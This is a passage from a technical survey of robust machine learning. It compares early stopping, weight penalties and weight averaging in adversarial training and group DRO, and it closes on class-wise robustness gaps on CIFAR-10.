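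Early stopping also explains much of the apparent advantage of TRADES, a more elaborate variant of adversarial training, over plain PGD training. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, while PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack. Under a slightly stronger attack, the errors were 45.0% and 43.2%, respectively. The PGD checkpoint was the best one on the test set, which slightly understates its error, but the TRADES result also relied on an early checkpoint. The public TRADES code ended training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, its error rose to 50.6%, close to the 51.4% of fully trained PGD.

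A training schedule can also have the stopping point built in. Rice and colleagues trained a network against one-step FGSM attacks for 50 epochs, while the learning rate rose and then fell back to zero. Its final robust error was 53.2%, compared with 53.7% for the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with sudden cuts in the learning rate. However, the network was undertrained if the schedule had too few epochs and overfit again if it had too many.

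### Stopping group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues stopped their image networks after one epoch and BERT after three, the usual number for BERT. The table compares these networks with the fully trained ones:

| Dataset and method | Worst-group training accuracy, stopped | Worst-group test accuracy, stopped | Worst-group test accuracy, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 7.1% | 6.7% | 60.0% |
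| Waterbirds, group DRO | 74.2% | 86.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA, ERM | 14.2% | 25.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 85.1% | 88.3% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 78.6% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 83.3% | 77.7% | 66.4% |

Stopping early improved group DRO's worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. It made ERM's far worse on the two image datasets and left it about the same on MultiNLI. The stopped ERM network for Waterbirds had learned to classify most images, with an average test accuracy of 93.8%, but it failed almost completely on one group. If that group was waterbirds on land, the network classified only four of the group's 56 training images correctly. Group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of stopped ERM, a small loss compared with its large gains on the worst group.

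One epoch may simply be the wrong time to stop ERM. In a second comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the stopping time and the weight penalty separately for each method, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also included upweighting, which draws examples from every group equally often:

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
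| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Even with the best stopping time and penalty, ERM did only slightly better than when fully trained. Simple upweighting was nearly as good as group DRO on the image datasets but worse than ERM on MultiNLI, where it apparently favored the rarest group and did worse on the others. Early stopping therefore preserves the effect of the group weights, even when they are badly chosen.

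### Two effects of stopping

In group DRO, early stopping keeps the network from memorizing minority examples, which shrinks the worst-case generalization gap. It also ends training before the group weights lose their influence.

The linear model's two training examples contain no noise to memorize, but continued training still erases the initial effect of the weights. Stopping after ten steps preserves more than half of that effect.

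The ERM results suggest that preventing memorization is not enough on its own, because stopping early did not help ERM. Full training raised its worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.7% to 60.0%, even though the network ended up fitting every training image. Some of what the network learned while fitting the minority examples must have carried over to new ones.

The table of stopped networks also shows how the two effects combine. After one epoch on CelebA, neither ERM nor group DRO had the large gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group that the fully trained networks had, so worst-group test accuracy depended mostly on worst-group training accuracy. The group weights raised that training accuracy from 14.2% with ERM to 85.1% with group DRO.

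Adversarial training normally has no group weights for early stopping to preserve. It weights every image equally throughout, and an attack of fixed radius does not weaken as the network fits its data. Early stopping therefore more likely helps by limiting memorization. This also fits the observation that robust training error is always higher at the best checkpoint than at the end of training.

The simulation by Peng and Yang suggests why stopping somewhat before a perfect fit could be enough, because the harm grew gradually as the fit became closer. Bringing a smooth estimate to within about 0.9 of each noisy training label raised its error under attack from 0.158 to 0.203, while bringing it to within 0.3 tripled the original error. The simulation concerns regression with one input and does not test early stopping itself.

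Memorized examples also appear to be fragile in the group setting. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed perturbation to the training inputs of fully trained ERM networks. This changed predictions far more often for minority examples than for examples that matched the spurious correlation. Kumar explains that the network classifies the majority by a shared rule but fits each minority example through details specific to it. This resembles the account of robust overfitting in which an attacker exploits memorized details. But Kumar's perturbation is not adversarial, and because the result concerns training examples, it doesn't show that memorization lowers accuracy on new minority examples.

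Wang, Chatterji and colleagues proposed a power-law loss that keeps importance weights useful after a network has fit its data. Comparing early-stopped and fully trained networks under this loss would further separate the two effects by showing how much preventing memorization adds.

### Weight penalties as a test

A strong enough penalty on large weights also keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, but without cutting training short. If early stopping worked in both settings only because it limits how closely the network fits, such a penalty should be a good substitute in both.

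For group DRO on images, a strong L2 penalty works nearly as well as early stopping. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, and worst-group test accuracy was 84.6% and 86.7%, respectively. ERM with the same penalties reached only 21.3% and 37.8%, lower than with the usual coefficient. When a network can't fit every example, ERM fits the smallest groups worst because they contribute little to the average loss.

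In adversarial training, penalties were a poor substitute. Rice and colleagues tried a range of $\ell_2$ penalties, which are proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and $\ell_1$ penalties, which use their absolute values. They also tested cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The table gives the best setting of each:

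| Method | Lowest robust test error during training | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

Rice and colleagues give two figures for the final error with the $\ell_2$ penalty, 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in an appendix. Both are well above the error with early stopping. Adding a penalty, cutout or mixup to early stopping brought no significant improvement.

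Very strong penalties eliminated robust overfitting, but only by preventing the network from learning enough. With the largest coefficients, robust training and test error were almost the same, and both were high. In contrast, the penalized group DRO networks still classified 97.5% of the worst group's training examples correctly on Waterbirds and 93.4% on CelebA.

The difference could come partly from how strong the penalties were in practice. A penalty's direct pull on the weights at each step is proportional to its coefficient times the learning rate. The coefficients were similar, since adversarially trained networks no longer overfit at 0.5 and 5, and group DRO on Waterbirds worked well at 1.0. However, Rice and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1, while Sagawa and colleagues used 0.00001 with their strong penalties. At the start of training, the pull from a coefficient of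 0.5 in adversarial training was therefore 5,000 times stronger than the pull from 1.0 in group DRO. Both studies also used batch normalization, which complicates the comparison because it cancels out changes in the overall scale of the weights before it.

Pretraining is another possible reason, because a strong penalty does more damage when the network still has to learn most of its features. Sagawa and colleagues started from networks pretrained on other images, and group DRO reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after one epoch, or about 38 SGD steps. Rice and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and their best checkpoint came after roughly 39,000 steps.

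A more recent experiment suggests that pretraining on other images isn't essential. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to small networks trained only on the task's own data, and a penalty coefficient of 0.1 generally worked best among values from 0.01 to 1.0. However, these networks had already been trained with ERM, so they did not have to learn features from scratch under the penalty.

The group weights may matter more than either of these differences. To help group DRO, a penalty only has to keep the training loss high enough for the weights to remain effective, as the theorem on small penalties implies. The loss can be high enough even when training accuracy is close to 100%, as on Waterbirds. Adversarial training has no such weights, so the penalty has to prevent harmful memorization while still letting the network learn robust features.

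On MultiNLI, penalties did not help group DRO either. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven coefficients from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than without a penalty. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that the penalty pulls the weights toward zero, which might erase what BERT learned in pretraining. Early stopping avoids this by leaving the weights close to their pretrained values. The theorem on penalties uses one that pulls the weights toward their starting point instead. Trying that penalty on MultiNLI would test this explanation.

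### Group adjustments

Even with a strong penalty, small groups had larger generalization gaps than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \Big\{ \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and the developer chooses the constant $C$ using validation data. With $C = 2$, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. For the two adjusted losses to be equal, the network's training loss must be about 0.23 lower on these waterbirds than on these landbirds.

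With the penalty unchanged, adjustments raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. CelebA's groups had more similar gaps, and even the smallest has 1,387 training images, for which $C = 2$ would add just 0.05. Too large a $C$ also does harm, as on Waterbirds, where $C = 4$ made the small groups do better and the large ones worse.

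The added term doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it has no gradient. It affects training only by shifting the group weights toward small groups. The improvement on Waterbirds is therefore further evidence that the weights matter, separately from the penalty that limits memorization.

This remedy does not directly apply to adversarial training, which minimizes the average loss over images. Adding a constant to each image's loss only shifts that average by a constant, so the best network stays the same. An adversarial version would also have to change how much each image counts in the average.

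Sagawa and colleagues report that adjustments also help when combined with early stopping. They did not study the combination in detail because the group losses are still changing when training stops.

### What validation data must measure

Early stopping works only if the validation score reflects the performance the developer wants. *Don't stop me now* (2026) makes this point about ordinary training, where the loss a network minimizes may not match the measure people judge it by. The validation score then effectively determines which network is kept. For robust training, average accuracy without an attack is a particularly misleading score, because it can keep improving while robust or worst-group accuracy falls.

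In adversarial training, measuring robust error on validation images takes fairly little compute. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images adds about 2% to the compute for an epoch that attacks 49,000 training images in the same way. Stronger attacks take more compute, and holding out images leaves slightly fewer for training. Stopping early also gives up some ordinary accuracy. The small network that Rice and colleagues stopped early had an error of 18.2% without an attack, compared with 15.7% for the fully trained network with an $\ell_2$ penalty.

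Group-robust training needs validation data with group labels and enough examples from the smallest group. In adversarial training, all 1,000 validation images count toward robust accuracy, but only images from the worst group count toward worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues used a balanced validation set for Waterbirds and warn that a set as skewed as the training data would make tuning harder and noisier.

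In most of the datasets on which Delzer and Bender tested group DRO, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one checkpoint has a true accuracy of 80% on a group and another has 60%. If their errors are independent, the worse checkpoint will score at least as well as the better one on two images about 54% of the time.

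Some of their results look like the product of such noise. They ran group DRO once with true group labels and once with labels estimated by clustering heat maps of what the network relied on. In the versions marked "two", both classes have a rare group, and in those marked "one", only one does:

| Task (spurious feature) | Worst-group accuracy before group DRO | With true labels | With estimated labels |
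|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, two | 1.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
| Brightness of a square, one | 12.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Smiling faces (watermark), two | 7.3% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Cancer in tissue images (hospital), one | 42.1% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

On the smiling faces, estimated labels gave much better results than true ones, although only 20% of the images that clustering assigned to one rare group belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to choosing checkpoints with only two validation images per minority group. On the tissue images, group DRO with estimated labels performed worse than the original network. For four other versions of the datasets, clustering did not produce usable labels.

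The right stopping time also varied widely, so one that works in one setup is a poor guide to another. Sagawa and colleagues got good results after one epoch, whereas Delzer and Bender's networks usually reached their highest validation accuracy after several hundred. Delzer and Bender used shorter epochs, with 800 images in most cases, and applied group DRO to networks that already relied on the spurious feature.

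### Stopping with fewer group labels

Group labels do not have to be exact to be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with a strong penalty but replaced gender with lipstick-wearing, a related attribute. They also added four attributes unrelated to the spurious correlation, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared to 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM.

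When no group labels are available, researchers can choose the checkpoint with the highest worst-class accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does this to keep comparisons fair. But if the validation data are as skewed as the Waterbirds training set, worst-class accuracy can be high even when the model fails on one group. Misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower accuracy on all waterbirds by only 5 points, compared with 50 in a validation set with balanced backgrounds.

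*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds when its method uses validation group labels, and 89.3% when it uses none and chooses the network by average validation accuracy. With group labels for only about 60 reference examples, it reached 89.8%. These small losses are encouraging, but average accuracy is a good guide here because the Waterbirds validation set resembles the test set. When 30% of the reference examples had the wrong class label, accuracy fell to 82.5%.

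Another approach is to estimate the groups and allow for noise. The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) trains in successive rounds and sorts the examples into groups itself. It stops when the estimated worst-group accuracy falls below the best value so far, $p$, by more than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples in the worst group. If $p$ is 80%, the accuracy has to fall by 7.8 points with 100 examples, but by 55 points with two. The rule thus avoids reacting to chance, but with very small groups it would hardly ever stop training. It also relies on the estimated groups being roughly correct.

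Kumar's method avoids choosing a stopping time. Many methods find minority examples by checking which ones a network gets wrong early in training, and developers usually use group labels to choose that early epoch. Kumar instead identifies the fragile examples after training, using two predictions per training example and no group labels, and then rebalances the training data. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when true group labels guided the rebalancing. Weight averaging also makes results depend less on choosing one good checkpoint.

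It may be possible to stop early without validation data. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes Label Wave, a method that tracks changes in a network's predictions on its training data. When training labels contained errors, Label Wave gave better checkpoints than using held-out data, across a range of validation set sizes and error rates. Those experiments used ordinary training, but adversarial training would be a natural next test because label noise is one proposed cause of robust overfitting.

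### Results on realistic data

Zhai and colleagues object that early stopping is not a general solution for group-robust methods. They accept that these methods with early stopping can beat ERM on some easy tasks. But they cite two large benchmark studies from 2021 in which the methods usually failed to improve significantly on ERM in realistic applications, even with early stopping. Delzer and Bender also describe independent benchmarks as mixed, with ERM sometimes matching or beating newer methods.

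The two studies disagree partly because their benchmarks test different things. One examined domain generalization, in which the test data come from environments absent from the training data. Group DRO protects only the groups in its training data, so a failure on that benchmark is weak evidence about whether early stopping preserves its group weights.

But group DRO can also bring little benefit when the groups are known. In one experiment, Delzer and Bender used the same CelebA task as Sagawa and colleagues, but with eight blond men in the training set instead of 1,387. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 43.0%, a gain within the margin of error for a test group of 165 images. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 88.9%. The experiments also differed in pretraining and in the network group DRO started from, so the number of minority examples may not explain the whole difference.

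## Does weight averaging help both?

Weight averaging replaces a network's final weights with their average over many training steps. In adversarial training, it usually raises robust accuracy by a point or two, but on its own it does not prevent robust overfitting. Its value for group DRO is less certain. Sagawa and colleagues compared fully trained, penalized and early-stopped networks but did not report results for averaged ones. The theory of reweighting gives little reason to expect a benefit if every network in the average already fits the training data.

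### How a running average works

The usual method keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training updates $\theta$ as usual, and developers use the average $\theta'$ only for testing and deployment. The decay rate $\tau$ is slightly below 1. Late in training, the weights from $k$ steps ago make up a share $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ of the average. With $\tau = 0.995$, the newest weights make up 0.5% of the average, those from 138 steps ago make up half as much, and the last 600 steps together make up 95%. A common measure of the averaging window's length is $1/(1-\tau)$, which is 200 steps here.

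The amount of training in 200 steps depends on the batch size. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used a decay rate of 0.995 per 1,024 images in their final recipe, so the window was about four passes through CIFAR-10. For batches of 512, they used the square root of 0.995, which keeps the window at the same number of images.

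An equal average instead gives the same share to every checkpoint since a chosen starting point. Its window grows as training continues, whereas a running average's window moves forward and drops the early weights.

### Flatter minima and ensembles

Averaging may help because it finds flatter minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The loss on new data differs slightly from the training loss as a function of the weights, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. If moving a distance $d$ from a minimum raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}hd^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, then a shift of a given size raises the loss ten times as much when $h$ is ten times as large. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, argue that averaging flattens the adversarial loss in this sense and so narrows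 the robust generalization gap.

The other explanation is that an averaged network imitates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. If the output is approximately linear in the weights over the range that $K$ checkpoints cover, then

$$f_{\bar\theta}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\theta_k}(x), \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

An ensemble only helps if its members make different errors. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared three checkpoints with similar robust accuracy from one training run. Of the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 55.7%.

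The linear approximation has limits. The averaged network's accuracy can dip just after the learning rate is cut, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to averaging very different weights. The ensemble argument requires networks to be nearly linear in their weights, whereas adversarial training tends to make them more linear in their inputs.

### Averaging in adversarial training

Gowal and colleagues tested weight averaging on a Wide ResNet with 36 million parameters, using validation images to choose checkpoints. Averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points from a baseline of 50.8%. The baseline's standard deviation across ten runs was only 0.23 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It was slightly larger than the 1.1 points gained by switching to TRADES.

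The averaged network also kept its higher accuracy for about 25 epochs, which makes the stopping time less critical. Without averaging, the best checkpoint came shortly after the second learning-rate cut and was easy to miss.

But the averaged network eventually overfits too. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs and cut the learning rate two-thirds of the way through, after which the averaged network's robust accuracy slowly declined. With their decay rate of 0.999 and batches of 512 images, the averaging window was about ten epochs long, while about 133 epochs remained after the cut. By the end, weights from before the cut made up only about two millionths of the average, so it consisted almost entirely of overfit networks.

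With ordinary random cropping, robust accuracy was highest at a decay rate of 0.9925, an averaging window of about 133 steps. Longer windows included too many checkpoints that had already lost robustness. With CutMix, which prevented robust overfitting, longer windows always helped.

Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that averaging works best when the checkpoints are equally robust but make different errors. Their figures for early-stopped networks support this only in part:

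| Changes to training images | Robust accuracy without averaging | With averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% | 7.5 |
| Random cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% | 5.0 |

The gain was larger with CutMix than with cropping, which fits their explanation. But it was largest when the images were left unchanged, which is when one would expect overfitting to be worst.

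Results are also mixed on how much weight averaging helps when extra data is used. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging still helped when 500,000 extra images had eliminated robust overfitting. But in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, the gain from averaging was only 0.7 points with 500,000 extra images, half the gain without them.

At a high learning rate, SGD keeps jumping around a good solution. Averaging also cancels some of this noise, which could explain the first row of the table. Cutting the learning rate reduces the noise too, but it makes memorization easier. Averaging might therefore give some of the same benefit without that harm, which would matter most when overfitting forces training to stop early. Gowal and colleagues' averaged network reached about 50% robust accuracy under PGD early in training, which is consistent with this explanation, but neither study tested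 it directly.

### Averaging combined with softer labels

Chen and colleagues combined weight averaging with distillation from a teacher network. Across five datasets and several attacks and training methods, the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.0 points and accuracy without an attack by 3.7 to 6.7 points.

Wang and colleagues, who attribute robust overfitting to an imbalance between trainer and attacker, measured how much averaging contributes on its own. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tested them with AutoAttack. The table also includes adversarial weight perturbation, which searches for flat minima by training the network against harmful changes to its weights:

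| Method | PreActResNet-18, best → final robust accuracy | Wide ResNet-34-10, best → final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.5% → 42.3% | 51.9% → 45.9% |
| Averaging | 49.9% → 43.8% | 52.7% → 46.3% |
| Averaging and distillation | 49.8% → 49.4% | 53.6% → 53.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1% → 49.9% | 53.3% → 53.4% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% → 51.2% | 54.8% → 54.8% |
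| Averaging and CutMix | 49.7% → 49.6% | 55.1% → 53.6% |
| ReBAT and CutMix | 50.2% → 50.2% | 55.8% → 55.7% |

Weight averaging improved both the best and the final checkpoint, but the drop in accuracy between them was slightly larger than in plain training. Adding distillation nearly eliminated the drop, as did adversarial weight perturbation. The latter result suggests that a flatter loss landscape may help, but any flattening from averaging alone was not enough to prevent the drop.

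Dong and colleagues found that how well weight averaging and distillation work together depends on the settings. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy fell by 5.9 points in plain training and 2.4 points with distillation alone. Adding averaging and a second teacher, trained without attacks, reduced the fall to 0.1 points. When they changed the averaging decay rate to 0.999, the fall grew to about 1 point.

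Their figures show almost no effect from the epoch at which averaging starts, although they suspected that it matters too. With a decay rate of 0.999, robust accuracy fell by 1.0 points when averaging began at epoch 0 and by 0.96 when it began at epoch 80. The formula implies this result. With batches of 128, the averaging window is less than three epochs long, so after 160 epochs of training the final average contains practically nothing from the first 80. The starting epoch would matter much more for an equally weighted average.

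The decay rate mattered less with better labels. When Dong and colleagues tuned the teacher's probabilities on validation data, the fall was at most 0.1 points with either starting epoch. On SVHN, the standard combination still lost 1.4 points, and tuning reduced this to 0.5. Distillation therefore seems to prevent more of the fall than averaging does.

### Rebalanced training

Wang and colleagues designed ReBAT (rebalanced adversarial training) to use the averaged network during training as well as afterward. For an attacked image $x$, the loss is

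$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the current network's predicted probabilities differ from those of the averaged network. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term.

This penalty slows the fitting of hard images. Suppose there are two classes and the averaged network gives the correct label of an attacked image a probability of 40%. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the current network gives that label a probability of 100%. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined loss is lowest at about 73%. As the averaged network's probability for the correct label rises, this minimum moves toward 100%, so the penalty delays memorization but may not prevent it.

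ReBAT also cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor than the usual ten. Even without the extra loss term, halving the learning rate left an averaged network with only slight robust overfitting and improved its best checkpoint. A variant, ReBAT++, also increases the attack radius after the cut to make the training images harder to memorize.

Training for more epochs no longer hurt robustness. With ReBAT and CutMix, the smaller network's final robust accuracy rose from 50.2% after 200 epochs to 51.3% after 500. With ordinary averaging and CutMix, it barely changed, from 49.6% to 49.7%. However, ReBAT and ReBAT++ lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs. The smaller network ended at 84.7% with plain adversarial training, 81.9% with ReBAT, and 78.9% with ReBAT++.

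Strong recipes from 2020 to 2023 combine averaging with other techniques. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data by combining averaging with TRADES, a large network and a smooth activation function. Rebuffi and colleagues raised the record to 60.1% by adding CutMix, and to 64.2% by also adding generated images. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) uses an averaged network as the teacher that supplies softer labels.

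### The convergence guarantee for group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues' convergence guarantee for group DRO with convex losses applies to the average of the network's weights over all training steps. It applies to the average because the network's weights and the group weights can circle a solution without converging to it.

If a model has one parameter $\theta$ and two groups have losses $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$, the worst-group loss is smallest at $\theta = 0$. When $\theta$ is positive, the first group has the higher loss, so its weight grows and training pushes $\theta$ down. When $\theta$ reaches zero, the first group's weight is still larger than the second's, so $\theta$ overshoots and the second group's weight begins to grow. With very small steps, $\theta$ repeats this cycle forever, but its average over each full cycle is exactly zero.

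For convex losses in general, let $\bar\theta$ be the average over $T$ steps. Then

$$\max_g \hat L_g(\bar\theta) \;\le\; \max_g \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat L_g(\theta^{(t)}) \;\le\; \min_\theta\max_g \hat L_g(\theta) + \varepsilon_T$$

The first inequality holds because the loss is convex, so the loss at an average is at most the average of the losses. The second holds because the group weights concentrate on the groups with the highest total loss, and the gradient steps do almost as well against these weights as any fixed $\theta$ could. With suitable step sizes, the error $\varepsilon_T$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

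This bound contains only training losses, so it applies to the worst-case training loss $\hat R$, not the generalization gap $R - \hat R$. The same argument would limit the loss on new data if every step used new examples, but in the fully trained CelebA run, group DRO passed over the same images 50 times.

The guarantee is also of little use once a network can fit every group. The one-parameter model needs averaging because lowering one group's loss raises the other's. A network that interpolates the training data has near-zero training loss on every group, so there is no such trade-off for averaging to resolve. On CelebA, group DRO already fit every group, and its only problem was the generalization gap.

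### Can averaging preserve the effect of group weights?

For overparameterized linear regression, averaging models that all fit the data cannot restore the effect of the group weights. If two settings of $\theta$ both fit every label and are both linear combinations of the training inputs, their average also has these two properties. Only one $\theta$ has both, and ERM started from zero reaches it too.

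An average that includes earlier steps can preserve the effect for longer. In the two-example model with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging slows the approach of the prediction for $(1,0,0)$ to 0, ERM's answer:

| Weights used for the prediction | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last weights | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Running average, $\tau = 0.9$ | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
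| Equal average since step 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

After ten steps, the running average is slightly behind the last weights because it still includes some of the starting point, which predicts 0. After 50 steps, the equal average preserves about ten times as much of the effect as the last weights, but it also approaches the ERM solution. Averaging here acts as partial early stopping. With logistic loss, the average also approaches the max-margin direction, because the latest and longest weight vectors eventually dominate it.

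Deep networks could behave differently, since averaging the weights of networks that fit the data may produce a network that does not. If each checkpoint memorizes an example through slightly different details, averaging may cancel some of the memorization. But this would not restore the influence of the group weights, because they affect only the gradient steps on $\theta$, and training never applies gradient steps to $\theta'$. A strong weight penalty works differently because it raises the loss of the network that group DRO is training. Adding ReBAT's extra loss term to group DRO might have a similar effect, at least while the current and averaged networks still disagree.

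The ensemble explanation also predicts different results for different datasets. Suppose three checkpoints make independent errors and are equally accurate on every image in a group. With two classes, a majority vote would raise accuracy from 76.9%, group DRO's final figure on Waterbirds, to 86.5%. On CelebA, the same vote would lower it from 41.1% to 36.8%, because most of the votes are wrong. Checkpoints from a single run share many errors, so the real changes would be smaller. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a vote can help even when each checkpoint's accuracy is below 50%, because the wrong votes may be split among several classes.

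Evidence from other kinds of averaging is encouraging but indirect. *Model soups* (2022) averages the weights of several networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different settings. One experiment used three networks trained with different image augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat minima. Individually, they scored 76.4% to 79.1% on ImageNet and 43.2% to 43.8% on test sets with shifted data. The network with their averaged weights scored 80.2% and 48.0%. Averaging therefore helped even when the training method was already designed to find flat minima, which suggests that flatness doesn't fully explain the benefit. However, a single network with a lower learning rate also scored 48.0% on the shifted data, and accuracy on shifted test sets can rise without any improvement in the worst group.

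### An experiment on CelebA

The CelebA setup of Sagawa and colleagues would provide a direct test, because group DRO lost its entire advantage there. An experimenter could train ERM and group DRO for 50 epochs with the usual weak penalty, then compare the last weights with three averages from the same runs:

- a running average with a decay rate of 0.995
- an equal average over the whole run
- an equal average that starts only after worst-group training accuracy reaches 100%.

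The run takes about 1,280 steps per epoch, so the running average would cover less than a sixth of an epoch. A five-epoch window would require a decay rate of about 0.99984. The experimenter would also have to recompute the batch normalization statistics for each averaged network, because the stored statistics were computed with different weights. The experiment would need several random starts because the worst group has only 180 test images.

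If only the average over the whole run improves group DRO, averaging is probably working as a form of early stopping. If the late average helps ERM and group DRO equally, that would suggest less memorization or a better ensemble. The most surprising result would be for the late average to help only group DRO, because that would mean the group weights had left a useful effect in networks that already fit their data. Importance weights still matter after interpolation under the power-law loss of Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, so repeating the test with that loss would show whether averaging adds anything when the weights keep their effect.

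## What happens when a network must resist attacks equally well in every class or group?

Adversarial training protects some classes far better than others. On CIFAR-10, a typical adversarially trained network recognizes about two thirds of car images under attack, but only about a sixth of cat images. Several methods therefore treat each class as a group and apply group weights, or something similar, to the adversarial loss. In the best results, robust accuracy on the worst class rises by 9 to 13 points. These experiments study worst-case attacks and worst-case classes in the same network, which avoids comparing different datasets and designs. However, they provide little evidence about how worst-class robustness changes late in training.

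### Easy and hard classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ERM with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where every class has 5,000 training images. They used a small residual network and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The table shows the two hardest and the two easiest classes:

| Class | Accuracy without attack, ERM | Accuracy without attack, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
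|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Average robust accuracy was 43.6%. The ERM network misclassified every attacked image in these classes, so adversarial training made all of them more robust, but by very different amounts. Adversarial training also tripled the accuracy gap between cars and cats on unattacked images, from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

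Much of the extra robust error on cats comes from images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Robust error is the share of these images plus the share that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes its answer. The first share was 34.8% for cats and 15.5% on average, a difference of 19 points. The second was 47.9% for cats and 40.9% on average, a difference of 7 points. Attacks also work better on cats, where they overturned 73% of the network's correct answers, compared with 48% overall.

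*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports class differences across many datasets, network designs, optimizers and learning rate schedules. In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn found that a small network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 had a robust accuracy of 65% on its best class and 0% on its worst. Even without an attack, it recognized only 1% of images in its worst class, compared with 39% for the worst class of a network trained with ERM.

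### Why adversarial training favors easy classes

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves of different widths. Suppose each input is a single number. The easy class is centered at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class is centered at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and an attack can move any input by up to 1. A classifier only has to choose the boundary between them:

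| The boundary minimizes | Error without attack, easy / hard | Error under attack, easy / hard | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error without attack | 4.8% / 12.1% | 25.5% / 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Average error under attack | 1.3% / 18.9% | 10.8% / 35.2% | 23.0% |
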